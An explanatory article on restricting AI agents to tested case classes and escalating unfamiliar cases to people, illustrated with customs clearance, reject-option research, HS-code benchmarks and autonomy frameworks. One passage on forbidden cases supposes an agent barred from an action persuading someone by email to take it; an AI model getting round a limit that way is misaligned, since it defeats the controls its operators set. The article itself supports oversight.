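# Limiting an AI agent to proven cases and sending unfamiliar ones to people

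## What does it mean to limit an AI agent to proven cases?

An AI agent is software, now usually built around a language model, that takes actions towards a goal instead of only answering questions. A company that uses one must decide which actions it may take without a person checking first. One approach is to test the agent on particular kinds of cases, let it act alone on the kinds where it has done well, and send everything else to a person.

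Customs clearance is a convenient example because the work arrives as separate cases with mostly checkable answers. To bring goods into a country, an importer or customs broker files an entry declaring what the product is, its HS code (the number that classifies it for customs), its country of origin, its value and any permits it needs. Countries share the first six digits of the HS code and add more of their own.

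A customs broker receives a shipment of 2,000 knitted cotton T-shirts from a supplier whose shirts it has cleared every month for years. The tariff code begins 6109.10, the origin has never changed, the goods need no permit, and the price per shirt is within a few cents of last month's. An agent that handled hundreds of such entries correctly in testing can file this one alone. Another shipment contains a drone with a tank and nozzles for spraying crops. Somebody has to work out whether the tariff treats it as an aircraft or a spraying machine, and whether its radio needs an approval. The agent might well get the entry right, but its tests included no drones, so nobody has grounds to expect that, and it should hand the shipment to a person.

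The boundary between the T-shirts and the drone is the agent's trust perimeter, which encloses the kinds of cases in which the agent may act without a person's prior approval. "Trust perimeter" is not a standard term. Machine-learning researchers working on the same idea mostly write about selective prediction or the reject option. Engineers of automated driving use the term "operational design domain" for the stated conditions under which they design a system to work. *Trust, Then Autonomy*, an essay on a personal website, describes a level of autonomy for systems that act alone "in well-tested scenarios", with human oversight at the boundary.

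A case class is a group of cases that share stated attributes, such as "knitted cotton T-shirts from an established supplier". The operator gathers evidence and gives permission for the whole group. A case class is proven once tests have shown, at a stated confidence, that the agent's error rate on it is below a stated limit. The agent can still make mistakes on a proven class. At an error rate of 0.5%, a broker who files 200 such entries a week will file about one wrong entry a week. The evidence can come from shadow mode, in which the agent runs on live cases while people make the real decisions, and later from an audit sample, a random selection of completed cases that people check afterwards.

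An unfamiliar case is one unlike those in the tests (the technical term is "out of distribution"), and escalation means handing a case to a person instead of acting on it. If the agent keeps an unfamiliar case because nothing flagged it as unfamiliar, that is a missed unfamiliar case. A false escalation is a familiar case that the agent sends to a person but would have handled correctly. The automation share is the fraction of all cases that the agent completes without a person. Machine-learning papers call this "coverage", which is easily confused with test coverage, or how much of the range of possible cases the tests have sampled.

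### Ability, evidence and permission

The agent's software may be able to clear the drone even if no test has demonstrated this. The operator decides separately whether the agent is allowed to do so.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, argue that discussions of agents conflate ability and permission, and they rate the two on separate five-step scales. The capability rating sets the maximum permission level. The operator chooses a level up to that maximum, based on how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could reverse it, and who would be accountable for it. The framework comes from ExxonMobil, where two working systems each run one level below their maximum. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It could do this unsupervised, but a bad repair can corrupt data that other systems depend on, so a person supervises it and approves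 consequential steps. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

Zheng and colleagues report no error rates for either system, so the two cases illustrate a policy without showing that it prevents mistakes. Their scheme also doesn't record test results separately. A high capability rating indicates that a system can plan and use tools, but not how often it gets a T-shirt entry right. A trust perimeter depends on that frequency, so an agent that can handle only T-shirts may be allowed to clear them, while a far more capable agent that nobody has tested on T-shirts is not.

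The evidence also has to cover the whole job. Agents often need to take many correct actions in a row, so rare failures add up, as Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper OpenAI published in 2023. A customs entry has at least five parts. If the agent gets each part right 99 times in 100, and the mistakes are independent, the whole entry is right only about 95 times in 100. A good record on HS codes alone is therefore not enough to treat an entry as proven. Shavit and colleagues describe a company that tested its troubleshooting agent separately on gathering information, calculation and reasoning. They note that such tests help locate faults but don't show whether the agent will chain the steps together reliably.

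### Unfamiliar, difficult and forbidden cases

Many familiar cases should also go to a person. Suppose the usual T-shirts arrive, but the supplier has written only "cotton blend" on the invoice. The tariff code is 6109.10 if the shirts are mostly cotton by weight and 6109.90 if they are mostly polyester. The agent has seen a thousand such shirts, but it cannot choose the code without knowing which fiber weighs more, and more training examples would not supply that information.

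*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that may decline to answer, calls a refusal in such a situation ambiguity rejection. The term covers cases where the available information does not determine the answer, and cases where the type of model is too simple to represent the true pattern. Refusing the drone would be novelty rejection, because the case lies too far from the training examples for anyone to trust the output. According to the survey, such cases can arise because no training set contains every situation, the world changes, sensors break, and some people design inputs to mislead a model.

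Ambiguous and novel cases need different handling. A person can often resolve the ambiguity about the blended shirts with one email to the supplier, and the agent could then finish the entry. The drone is novel, so it needs someone who can classify drones, and if more drones follow, the operator may want to collect enough of them to test the agent on a new class of case. The two kinds of case are also detected differently. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that a filter in front of the model, which measures only how much a case resembles the training data, typically detects only novelty. To detect ambiguity, the system has to use the model's own output, usually some measure of its confidence.

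A forbidden case may be both familiar and easy. An operator can decide that no agent may ever file an entry for military goods, whatever its record, because the consequences of one mistake are unacceptable or because a named person must be responsible. More testing does not make such a case permissible. Shavit and colleagues distinguish actions that need a person's approval, such as a large and irreversible payment, from actions that a system should have no means of taking, such as controlling weapons. They also warn that a hard-coded ban may not be enough, because an agent that cannot take an action itself might still send an email that persuades somebody else to take it. A broker who bars the agent from filing certain entries should therefore also check whom it can write to.

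### The error sum

Whether a perimeter is worth having comes down to a sum:

**expected errors = (familiar cases kept × the agent's error rate on them) + (missed unfamiliar cases × the agent's error rate on them) + (escalated cases × the human error rate)**

Suppose a broker receives 1,000 cases, 900 of them familiar and 100 unfamiliar. The agent gets 0.5% of familiar cases and 30% of unfamiliar ones wrong, and people get 2% of their cases wrong, familiar or not. The agent keeps all the familiar cases, and the check for unfamiliar cases misses one in five of them. These figures are invented to show how the terms interact.

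The 900 familiar cases produce 4.5 errors. The 20 missed unfamiliar cases produce 6, more than all the familiar ones combined. The 80 unfamiliar cases that reach a person produce 1.6, for a total of 12.1. If the agent had kept every case, the total would have been 34.5.

| Arrangement | Errors on familiar cases kept | Errors on unfamiliar cases kept | Errors by people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
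| Agent keeps everything | 4.5 | 30 | 0 | 34.5 |
| People do everything | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Perimeter, half of unfamiliar cases missed | 4.5 | 15 | 1 | 20.5 |
| Perimeter, one in five missed | 4.5 | 6 | 1.6 | 12.1 |
| Perimeter, none missed | 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 6.5 |

With these numbers, an office that uses the perimeter makes fewer mistakes than an all-human office only if the check catches more than about half of the unfamiliar cases. If it catches fewer, the broker's office works faster but makes more mistakes, even though the agent is four times as accurate as a person on the cases it was tested for.

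The two sorting mistakes also differ greatly in how many errors they add. Each unfamiliar case that the agent keeps adds 0.28 expected errors compared with sending it to a person (30% minus 2%). Each familiar case that goes to a person needlessly adds 0.015 (2% minus 0.5%). The broker could therefore send 18 familiar cases to people needlessly to catch one more unfamiliar case and still expect slightly fewer errors, but staff would have to do those 18 entries.

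The automation share is a poor guide to any of this. In the example it is 92%, because the agent completes 920 cases, and it would rise to 100% if the check missed every unfamiliar case. The agent's 0.5% error rate from testing is also misleading. A manager who applies it to all 920 completed entries will expect four or five errors, but there will be ten or eleven.

The sum is crude because it uses the same 2% human error rate for drones as for T-shirts, which is probably too low for drones. If people err on 10% of unfamiliar cases, the total rises from 12.1 errors to 18.5, though an all-human office would then make 28. The sum also counts all mistakes equally, whether the result is a slightly wrong duty on shirts or an unlicensed chemical on a lorry. An operator who cares about the difference can weight each term by how serious its errors are.

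### Where the idea comes from

The oldest part of this idea is a machine that may decline to answer. Chow (1957) described one in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, while working at the Burroughs Corporation on machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. The machine turned each character into a set of voltages and computed how probable those voltages would be if the character were a 0, a 1 and so on. With bad printing, the voltages could be almost equally probable for two different characters. Chow gave the machine an extra output, "reject", and derived when to use it from how much harm a misreading does compared with a rejection. He also let some misreadings count as worse than others, since taking a four for an asterisk may do less harm than taking it for a nine.

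Chow assumed that the designer already had the complete list of characters and the statistics of the noise. His rule, which gives the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate, compares the candidate characters only with one another. A mark that isn't on the list can match 7 badly and every other character much worse, in which case the machine reads it as a 7 instead of rejecting it. The rule therefore handles ambiguous cases, such as the smudged four or the blended T-shirts in customs, but offers no protection against unfamiliar ones such as the drone.

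*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) dates the reject option from that paper, while Hendrickx and colleagues begin with Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Chow set out the general relation between errors and rejections and showed that one can compute the error rate directly from the pattern of rejections. Fukunaga and Kessell (1972), in *Application of Optimum Error-Reject Functions*, turned this into a check that needs no correct answers. It compares how often the system rejects with how often its statistical model predicts that it should. They also found that the calculated error rate is too low when the designer has to estimate the model's parameters from data, which is the normal situation.

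Automated driving introduced the practice of specifying in advance the conditions in which a system may operate, called its operational design domain. Shavit and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the difficulty of judging reliability in unanticipated conditions had significantly slowed the deployment of self-driving cars, and they expected much the same for agents. They asked deployers to assess whether an agent performs reliably across the conditions it is likely to encounter. They offered few better methods than testing the whole system in conditions as close as possible to real use, and they advised relying on human approval for high-stakes actions until evaluation matured.

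In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability, and define five levels by the role left to the user. In a customs office, for example, a clerk at level 1 would be an operator who prepares the entry and occasionally asks the agent for a suggested code. At level 2, the clerk is a collaborator who divides the entry with the agent, and either can take over the other's part. At level 3, the agent does most of the work and consults the clerk for knowledge and preferences. At level 4, the clerk is an approver who hears from the agent only when it is stuck or when an action needs a signature. At level 5, the clerk is an observer with a log to read and an emergency off-switch.

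They also propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would state the highest level at which a given agent may operate in a given environment. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it. One level per agent and environment is too coarse for the customs office, though, because the same agent on the same desk should clear T-shirts unsupervised but only assist with drones. A trust perimeter in effect sets the level for each class of case.

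Overall, an agent with a perimeter is closest to level 4, since it works alone until something requires a person. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent at that level can reliably know when to seek approval. They have mainly consequential actions in mind, but unfamiliar cases pose the same difficulty. For example, a rule that sends drones to a clerk would miss a drone that the supplier described on the invoice as "garden equipment".

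## Which customs work is left to AI, and which goes to people?

To clear the 2,000 T-shirts, a person or program must read the supplier's documents, choose the HS code, establish the origin and value, check for permits, file the entry and answer any questions from customs officers. If even one of these six steps is unusual, the entry goes to a person.

### What is routine and what is unusual at each step

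The documents arrive as scans, PDFs and email attachments. Copying the price and quantity from an invoice is routine when the supplier has used the same layout for years. C.H. Robinson, an American freight company, announced in autumn 2026 that its AI agents and other software now sort more than four dozen types of customs document, attach each document to its shipment, extract the data and request whatever is missing. But if the invoice lists 2,000 shirts and the packing list 2,200, a person still has to ask the supplier which number is right, even if the agent copied both correctly.

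Choosing the code is harder. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, argue that this is mainly because the rules compete, not because there are so many of them. A classifier has to consider a product's material, form and function, which component gives a mixed product its essential character, whether the product counts as a part or a whole machine, and whether the tariff names it specifically or only covers it in a catch-all heading. The tariff's notes then determine which consideration takes precedence.

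A reel of 1.75 mm 3D-printer filament made of the plastic PLA belongs under heading 39.16, for plastic monofilaments, because the notes to the plastics chapter put form ahead of material. Classifying it by material alone would give the wrong code, 3907.70, for polylactic acid. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work for Chinese customs, report that language models typically make this kind of mistake. The models get one consideration right, usually material, but ignore the others and produce a fluent explanation that cites rules. An agent can therefore misclassify a new product even when the description is complete.

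For the T-shirts, origin and value come directly from the invoice. Both can become wrong without any visible change in the paperwork. If the supplier moves its sewing to a factory in another country, the origin on last month's template may no longer be true. If the buyer starts supplying the fabric free of charge, the invoice price leaves out part of the value customs should count. An agent that compares this invoice with the previous twenty will miss both changes, because the invoice shows neither.

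Unlike the T-shirts, many goods also involve an agency other than customs. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, regulates food entering the United States. If an importer brings in the same goods as always, the check only requires looking up which permits past shipments needed. That list doesn't help with a new product, because someone first has to work out which agencies might regulate it.

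The duty depends on the date as well as the goods. According to Thomson Reuters' *AI and reasonable care in trade compliance* (2026), US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) published fewer than 180 regulatory updates in 2020 and more than 520 in 2025. Flexport (2026), a logistics company that also files customs entries, says US tariff policy changed every week and a half during 2025. Both companies sell help with this problem, but anyone who imported goods that year is unlikely to dispute that the rules were changing more often. If a new tariff on T-shirts was introduced last week, their code is still the same, but the agent's good record on them is no longer evidence that it will get the duty right.

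Once the data is complete, filing is mostly a matter of sending it. Queries from customs officers vary more, from routine requests for a copy of the invoice to doubts about the code, which call for reasons. Zhang and colleagues point out that a system can choose the right code but cite a rule that doesn't support it. Nobody notices this as long as the entry goes through, but if an officer questions the code, the broker has a poor answer. Their system attaches the relevant chapter and section notes, word for word, to each stage of its decision so that a person can check the argument as well as the result.

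### UPS clears more parcels without reducing the work left to people

The largest public figures on automated clearance come from UPS, a parcel carrier that is also one of the world's biggest customs brokers. Until August 2025, the de minimis exemption let goods worth less than $800 enter the United States duty-free. Supply Chain Dive reported that the government ended the exemption on 29 August, and low-value parcels then faced tariffs and much stricter entry requirements.

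UPS's chief executive, Carol Tomé, described the effect to investors that October, according to AlphaStreet's *United Parcel Service, inc (UPS) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). In March, 13,000 packages a day needed this kind of clearance, and UPS cleared about 21% of them without manual intervention. In September, 112,000 a day needed it, and UPS cleared 90% of them that way.

| | March 2025 | September 2025 |
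|---|---|---|
| Packages needing clearance per day | 13,000 | 112,000 |
| Cleared without manual intervention | 21% | 90% |
| Left for people per day | about 10,270 | about 11,200 |

The share of packages handled by the software rose from 21% to 90%, but people ended up with about 9% more packages than before. The software was still very useful, because at the March share UPS staff would have faced some 88,000 packages a day.

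The work changed, so the jump also needn't mean that the software became four times better at the same work. Suppose that March's 13,000 packages were still arriving in September and the software cleared only 21% of them. UPS would reach 90% overall if it cleared 99% of the other 99,000. That is an extreme assumption, and UPS did improve its tools. Tomé said the company had added "agentic AI" to its brokerage, and its head of data analytics told Supply Chain Dive (2026) that UPS uses AI to check product codes and tariff rules. But adding many simple cases raises the automation share even if the software doesn't improve, and Tomé's figures don't separate the old kinds of package from the new.

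The packages left over in September probably also took longer to process. Several national postal services had stopped sending parcels to the United States, so private individuals turned to carriers such as UPS and sent things without the information needed to clear them. Kate Gutmann, who runs UPS's international business, described making multiple calls to such shippers, a good portion of them about food. Most of these cases resemble the "cotton blend" invoice more than the crop-spraying drone, because the missing information had to come from the sender abroad.

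Some of the parcels never cleared. In autumn 2025, UPS told Supply Chain Dive that it would return a parcel at the shipper's expense if it couldn't get the missing information, or dispose of it if the customer didn't respond. Tom's Hardware's *UPS reportedly destroying packages due to customs confusion* cited an NBC News report that thousands of packages were stuck at UPS hubs. UPS acknowledged to Fox Business that "many packages" could not clear because of missing or incomplete information, but it gave no number. The Spokesman-Review published the account of a business owner who had problems with UPS shipments worth about $6,000 and expected to lose a very big customer. His FedEx and DHL shipments arrived in the same period.

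UPS's other statistics measure how quickly packages clear customs, so they don't answer these reports. UPS told Supply Chain Dive that it cleared more than 90% of packages on the first day. On the earnings call, Gutmann put the figure at up to 97% for the preceding week and a half, and The Next Web reported 97% again in June 2026. A package counts as a first-day clearance even if a clerk had to help clear it, while one that software files alone may still wait for an inspection. At September's volume, a 97% rate would also leave more than 3,000 packages a day waiting beyond the first day.

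None of these figures is an error rate, because a package that clears with the wrong code still counts as a success in the 90% if nobody catches the mistake.

### What Flexport and C.H. Robinson measure instead

In February 2026, Flexport's founder, Ryan Petersen, said the company had reduced errors on its US customs filings to 0.2%. Based on "what we know of other customs brokers", he estimated that this was ten times better than any other broker, which would mean that the others have error rates of about 2% or higher.

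An error rate of 0.2% would be excellent, but Flexport doesn't define an error, give the number of filings it examined or name anyone outside the company who checked them. If Flexport counts each of the five parts of an entry separately, 0.2% per part could mean a mistake in about 1% of entries. Petersen made the claim while launching an AI agent that audits old entries, and Flexport had first tried that agent on its own filings. If the agent also produced the 0.2% figure, it would have counted as correct any mistake it shares with the system that wrote the entries.

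Flexport doesn't report what share of the work it automates either. Its agents may file most entries alone with a 0.2% error rate, or experienced brokers may correct nearly everything before it goes out. The agents would deserve much more trust in the first case than in the second.

C.H. Robinson reports that its customs software has reduced the time spent by 23%. The software takes over the paperwork on every shipment, and brokers keep what the company calls "critical validation and compliance steps". The 23% isn't comparable to UPS's 90%, which is the share of packages that pass without manual intervention. C.H. Robinson doesn't report such a share, which is natural given how it divides the work, but it doesn't report an error rate either. This cautious division has its own weakness, because a broker who validates data that the software extracted has to notice an error in a form that already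 looks finished.

### Independent tests of classification

Researchers have tested one step, choosing the customs code, much more openly than any company has tested the whole job. Their results look much worse than UPS's 90%.

For *HSCodeComp*, Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's international e-commerce business assembled 632 products from a large online marketplace. Each AI system received a product's title, attributes, category and price, and in some runs its picture, and had to give the full ten-digit customs code. Two human experts had independently coded every product, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The team dropped products for which neither code was valid. Another expert recoded a random tenth of the products and disagreed with 2% of the codes.

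The best system, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 with web search and access to the pictures, got 46.8% of the codes right at ten digits and 62.4% at six. GPT-5 without tools got 29.3% and 60.0%. Search therefore helped very little with the first six digits, which are shared internationally, but a great deal with the national digits, where the model lacks an up-to-date tariff schedule.

In *ATLAS*, Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025) trained an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, on about 18,000 published letters in which CBP rules on the code for a particular product. They tested it on 200 other rulings. It got all ten digits of the code right in 40% of them, compared with 25% for GPT-5-Thinking. For the first six digits, the figures were 57.5% and 55.5%, a difference of four rulings. With 200 test cases, the 40% has a margin of error of about seven points either way. Both authors work for Flexify.AI,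 which offers a tariff tool.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested a system on HSCodeComp. They fixed the order of its steps instead of letting an agent plan its own search. The system extracts the product's attributes, retrieves about forty candidate headings, uses the tariff's notes to narrow them to ten and then to three, and only then chooses a six-digit code. It got 64.2% of the six-digit codes right. The correct code was among its first three suggestions 78.3% of the time, which would help a clerk who picks from a list, but an agent filing alone has to commit to the first suggestion.

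| Test | System | Six digits | Ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSCodeComp, 632 products | GPT-5 with pictures, no tools | 60.0% | 29.3% |
| HSCodeComp | Best agent, GPT-5 with search and pictures | 62.4% | 46.8% |
| HSCodeComp | Zhang and colleagues' fixed sequence | 64.2% | — |
| HSCodeComp | Human experts, as given by Yang and colleagues | — | 95.0% |
| ATLAS, 200 rulings | GPT-5-Thinking | 55.5% | 25.0% |
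| ATLAS | Llama 3.3 trained on rulings | 57.5% | 40.0% |

The human figure is somewhat suspect because experts wrote the answer key, so scoring other experts against it partly measures whether people in the same trade agree. Zhang and colleagues examined all 226 products on which their system and the key differed at six digits, and concluded that a "non-trivial fraction" of the key may break the general rules of the tariff. They have an obvious interest in that conclusion. But if customs staff and e-commerce specialists can disagree about the correct code, some of the machines' errors are disputes, and an agent's measured error rate depends on whose answers the tester uses. *ATLAS* includes no human comparison.

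Both 2025 tests also used models that are now more than a year old. Newer models may do considerably better, so the scores are poor evidence of what is possible in late 2026.

These test results don't contradict UPS's figures. The main reason is the choice of goods, not the age of the models. Yang and colleagues removed products that shared a category and a code with one already in the set, so that common, easy goods would not dominate. Customs rulings cover goods that somebody was unsure enough to ask about. A broker's real traffic is full of the repetition that both tests exclude, such as the same shirts every month, often with a code that a person settled years ago. UPS had also changed its shipping systems to collect more of the required data from the sender, so its software may often have checked a code that somebody else supplied.

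An agent's average accuracy over assorted products therefore doesn't show whether it should be allowed to clear T-shirts. In HSCodeComp, accuracy averaged over all the systems tested was 47% for hair extensions and wigs but below 18% for tools, jewelry and household goods. Narrow systems can also do much better on the goods they were trained on. Zhang and colleagues cite a model developed with the Korea Customs Service that put the correct code among its top three for 93.9% of cases in a set of 925 difficult subheadings. They add that such models don't reason through the tariff's rules and are strong only on the kinds of goods they were trained on. That is a serious defect in a general classifier, but it is acceptable in an agent that handles only those kinds of goods.

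The errors in HSCodeComp are more discouraging than the average scores because simple checks would miss many of them. Language models without tools sometimes invented codes that don't exist, which a lookup can detect. Agents with search rarely did this, and their errors were usually real, current codes for the wrong product. Yang and colleagues also ran their agent up to sixteen times on each product and took the majority answer. This barely improved the result, so the runs must often have agreed on a mistake. Asking the agent to reconsider its answer made the results very slightly worse. Giving the best agent the decision rules that human experts use also lowered its score, from 46.8% to 43.8%.

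### What US law reserves for licensed brokers

Which customs work can be left to AI depends on the law as well as on accuracy. In the United States, only a licensed customs broker may conduct "customs business" for somebody else, and on 16 January 2026 CBP applied that rule to an AI tool in ruling HQ H350722. The ruling concerned a foreign online platform with no broker's license. Importers uploaded their shipping documents to the platform, which connected them with independent brokers and offered software to help with the entry.

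One tool suggested tariff codes based on a product's name, material and use. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Clarifies Limits for Importer Services Tech Platforms*, CBP had no objection as long as the suggestions stopped at six digits, because that is general information unconnected to a particular entry. Giving eight or ten digits to customers who had engaged a broker through the platform would count as directing them on how to prepare the entry, which requires a license. Finn (2026), in *CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI*, describes a narrow exception under which a tool may remain permissible if it gives only general guidance, operates independently of any broker service and carries a meaningful disclaimer.

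CBP was stricter about a simpler tool that read shipping documents and copied the data into a draft entry. The legal definition of customs business covers preparing any part of a document intended for customs, in any format, so deciding which details belong on an entry requires a license. Diaz Trade Law's *Even AI Needs A License* (2026) quotes CBP as applying this to data extracted "manually or automatically".

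The line between the two depends very little on difficulty. An unlicensed tool may suggest the first six digits of a tariff code, which involve the hard questions of material, form and function, but it isn't allowed to copy a quantity from an invoice, which is among the easiest jobs in the office. A perfect score on HSCodeComp wouldn't change either rule. The tasks the tool isn't allowed to do are forbidden cases in the sense of the previous section, except that the operator didn't choose to forbid them and can't allow them.

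Thomson Reuters draws a much broader lesson from the ruling: that a human in the loop is now "a legal requirement", with a broker or importer making the final determination each time. Diaz Trade Law similarly concludes that AI cannot replace brokers. But according to the accounts by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg and Finn, the company's activities were unlawful because it had no license. Those accounts don't describe CBP deciding how a licensed broker must divide work between its staff and software. A platform without a license has to stop at six digits. Whether UPS may let software complete all ten under its own license depends instead on what the law expects of brokers and importers when they supervise their work.

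### Who answers for the agent's mistake

The importer of record, the person or company legally responsible for bringing in the goods, owes customs "reasonable care" under section 1484 of title 19 of the US Code. Thomson Reuters adds that the broker is professionally accountable for work done on a client's behalf. The broker must also supervise the customs business conducted under its license, and neither Thomson Reuters nor the law firms mention an exemption for work done by software. The agent has no license or money of its own, so if it files the blended T-shirts under the cotton code, customs will seek the correct duty from the importer, who may then turn to the broker.

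A wrong code can cost more than the missing duty. Zhang and colleagues list later duty adjustments, held shipments and civil penalties among the consequences. The code also determines whether export controls or anti-dumping duties apply. Flexport's 0.2% figure doesn't show how many of the mistakes had consequences beyond the missing duty.

Reasonable care is a standard of conduct, so an importer can meet it and still be wrong about a code. Thomson Reuters advises keeping a record of the question put to the AI, its answer, the sources a person checked and the decision that person made. In its view, this meets the standard, but relying on an AI answer without such validation does not. This is a software vendor's reading, and taken literally, it means an agent could not file anything alone. Somebody defending a trust perimeter would say that the importer exercised care by testing the class of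 cases beforehand and auditing a sample afterwards. That seems reasonable, but neither Thomson Reuters nor the law firms cite a case in which CBP accepted or rejected this argument.

The end of the duty exemption complicated the question of who is responsible for these entries. Experts told Supply Chain Dive that the American buyer is now the importer of record for many cross-border purchases and bears much of the burden of getting the goods released. Someone who orders a sweater from abroad may therefore be legally responsible for an entry that a carrier's software completed and no person read. The buyer, who may never have heard of an HS code, has a legal duty to use reasonable care, even though the carrier decides which entries its software completes alone and saves the labor.

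## How is the tested region written down?

A broker that claims to have tested its agent on T-shirts needs to describe those T-shirts precisely enough that everyone would sort the same shipment the same way. "Routine clothing" is too vague, because two clerks could disagree about what it includes and no program could check a shipment against it. Most existing formats for such descriptions derive from automated driving.

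### The operational design domain in driving

SAE International (2021), which publishes engineering standards for vehicles, says that conditions such as weather, geography, time of day, and features of the road or traffic can define an operational design domain. In one of its examples, a truck carries parts from a seaport along a set route to a distribution center 30 miles away, only in the daytime.

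The International Organization for Standardization's *Road Vehicles* (2023) provides a vocabulary and a format for writing these conditions down. It sorts them into scenery (such as lanes and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain, light and connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). Whoever defines a domain lists the conditions it includes, those it excludes and those it allows only under some further condition. The boundaries should be objective, so a limit on rain should be a measurable rate of rainfall rather than "light rain".

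ISO also distinguishes the design domain from the target operational domain, which is the real conditions where the vehicle will drive. It accepts that no practical definition will cover everything that can happen there, so the vehicle needs a fallback for when it leaves its design domain. In a customs office, the target domain is everything that arrives at the broker's desk, including the drone.

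An operational design domain records what a manufacturer intended, which may differ from what anyone has tested. SAE International says that manufacturers assign its levels of driving automation according to the design rather than by measurement. A car designed to drive anywhere keeps its level even if it meets a road it can't manage. Similarly, a broker could write an excellent description of T-shirt entries without ever running a test. ISO therefore requires developers to check how much of the domain their test scenarios cover, and it recommends tests outside the domain too. It leaves the test procedures to other documents.

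### From roads to AI agents

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) makes the case for using the same idea outside driving. She argues that a general-purpose model has too many applications for anyone to assess its safety for every conceivable task. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, not vehicles in general.

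Khlaaf replaces roads and weather with five categories: the field of application, the people involved, the part of the system where a harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age or race, and the assets at stake. An assessor works through the combinations and asks what could go wrong in each. One of her examples is a skin-cancer classifier that misses cancers on darker skin because darker skin was underrepresented in its training data. This is a method for finding harms, and its categories are too coarse to define the tested region, since "manufacturing and commerce" would cover both T-shirts and crop-spraying drones.

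For agents built on language models, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, treat the domain as a certified subset of all the states the world could be in. They describe those states by physical layout, what the sensors can perceive, context such as the time of day, rules about who may authorize what, and social constraints such as privacy. Before the agent acts, the system estimates the current state and decides whether it lies inside the subset. The answer is yes or no. If it is yes, a further rule sets how much freedom the agent gets:

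**autonomy envelope = (autonomy level, permitted tools, how far the agent may proceed before a checkpoint)**

In an example from Bensalem and colleagues, a caregiver tells a robot to visit three rooms. One is closed for a clinical procedure, so the system blocks that visit. The corridor to another is badly lit but still within the domain, so the robot may use it at reduced speed. Similarly, if the duty on T-shirts changes overnight, a customs office could let its agent prepare entries but not file them until somebody has checked the new rate. Bensalem and colleagues only sketch the robot's system, and the probabilities in their example are illustrative.

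*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for agents that run computer networks. Each level of autonomy comes with a list of tools for reading, a list of tools for making changes, and checks that the agent cannot bypass. The survey, which draws on 185 records, found fairly strong evidence for agents that look things up and diagnose faults, and much less for agents that change a network's configuration. A boundary that names only the kind of case would miss this difference, because an agent may be good at reading T-shirt invoices but untested at filing T-shirt entries.

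### The Agent Reliability Profile

The fullest recent scheme covers both the cases and the actions, and it comes from finance. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document for each agent that a bank uses. Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks, and several of his coauthors work with MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. The paper is a working draft that they circulated for comment in September 2026. It is not an adopted standard, and its two worked examples are illustrations.

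A Profile makes one claim: this agent works reliably at a stated autonomy tier, within a stated domain, for stated actions, under stated controls. Hsu and colleagues write the scope of the claim for a deployment *D* as

**S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)**

where T is the tier, O the operational design domain, A⁺ and A⁻ the permitted and prohibited actions, and C the controls.

There are five tiers. At T0 the agent only reads or suggests, and at T1 it helps with single actions that a person starts. At T2 it carries out a task of several steps, but a person approves every consequential action. At T3 it handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or when a defined warning sign appears. At T4 nobody approves actions as they happen, software blocks anything outside the limits, and the system must reach a safe state by itself if it cannot continue.

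These tiers depend on evidence, which makes them very different from the driving levels. Suppose a clerk must approve every entry an agent makes but clicks "yes" within two seconds each time. Hsu and colleagues would classify that agent as T3 even though it is configured as T2.

The draft lists twelve classes of actions and grades them by how hard an action is to undo and how serious its consequences are. This table adds customs examples to the draft's financial ones.

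| Class | Customs example | Reversibility according to Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read or retrieve | Look up a supplier's past entries | Not applicable |
| A2 Analyse or compute | Calculate the duty | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Prepare an entry for a clerk to file | Fully reversible |
| A4 Recommend or route | Send the drone to a specialist | Fully reversible |
| A5 Write internally | Add a note to the shipment's file | Reversible |
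| A6 Submit or commit internally | Close the shipment's file | Semi-reversible |
| A7 Communicate externally | Ask a supplier about fiber content | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Book a delivery slot that the broker can cancel | Partially reversible |
| A9 Move funds | Pay the duty | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | File the entry | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Open another client's records to the agent | Irreversible and risk-amplifying |
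| A12 Delegate or create agents | Start a second agent that files entries | Amplifying |

The list is only roughly in order of reversibility, since a cancellable booking (A8) is easier to undo than an email (A7). "Irreversible" is also too strong for many customs entries, which importers can often correct after filing. But the list does separate drafting entries (A3) from filing them (A10), two permissions that a broker might otherwise grant together.

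The action list doesn't distinguish T-shirts from drones, because filing an entry for either is an A10 action. The domain has to make that distinction. Hsu and colleagues offer only a starting point for defining domains, a list of 52 candidate uses in finance, from mortgage applications to insurance claims, which they expect others to extend.

A Profile names both permitted and prohibited actions, and a tester can check them against what the agent's login allows. If the policy limits the agent to reading but the login also lets it write, the claim fails. The controls come from a catalog of 55, including limited credentials, spending caps, approval steps, complete logs and a way to undo changes. Hsu and colleagues would test these controls together because each catches different failures.

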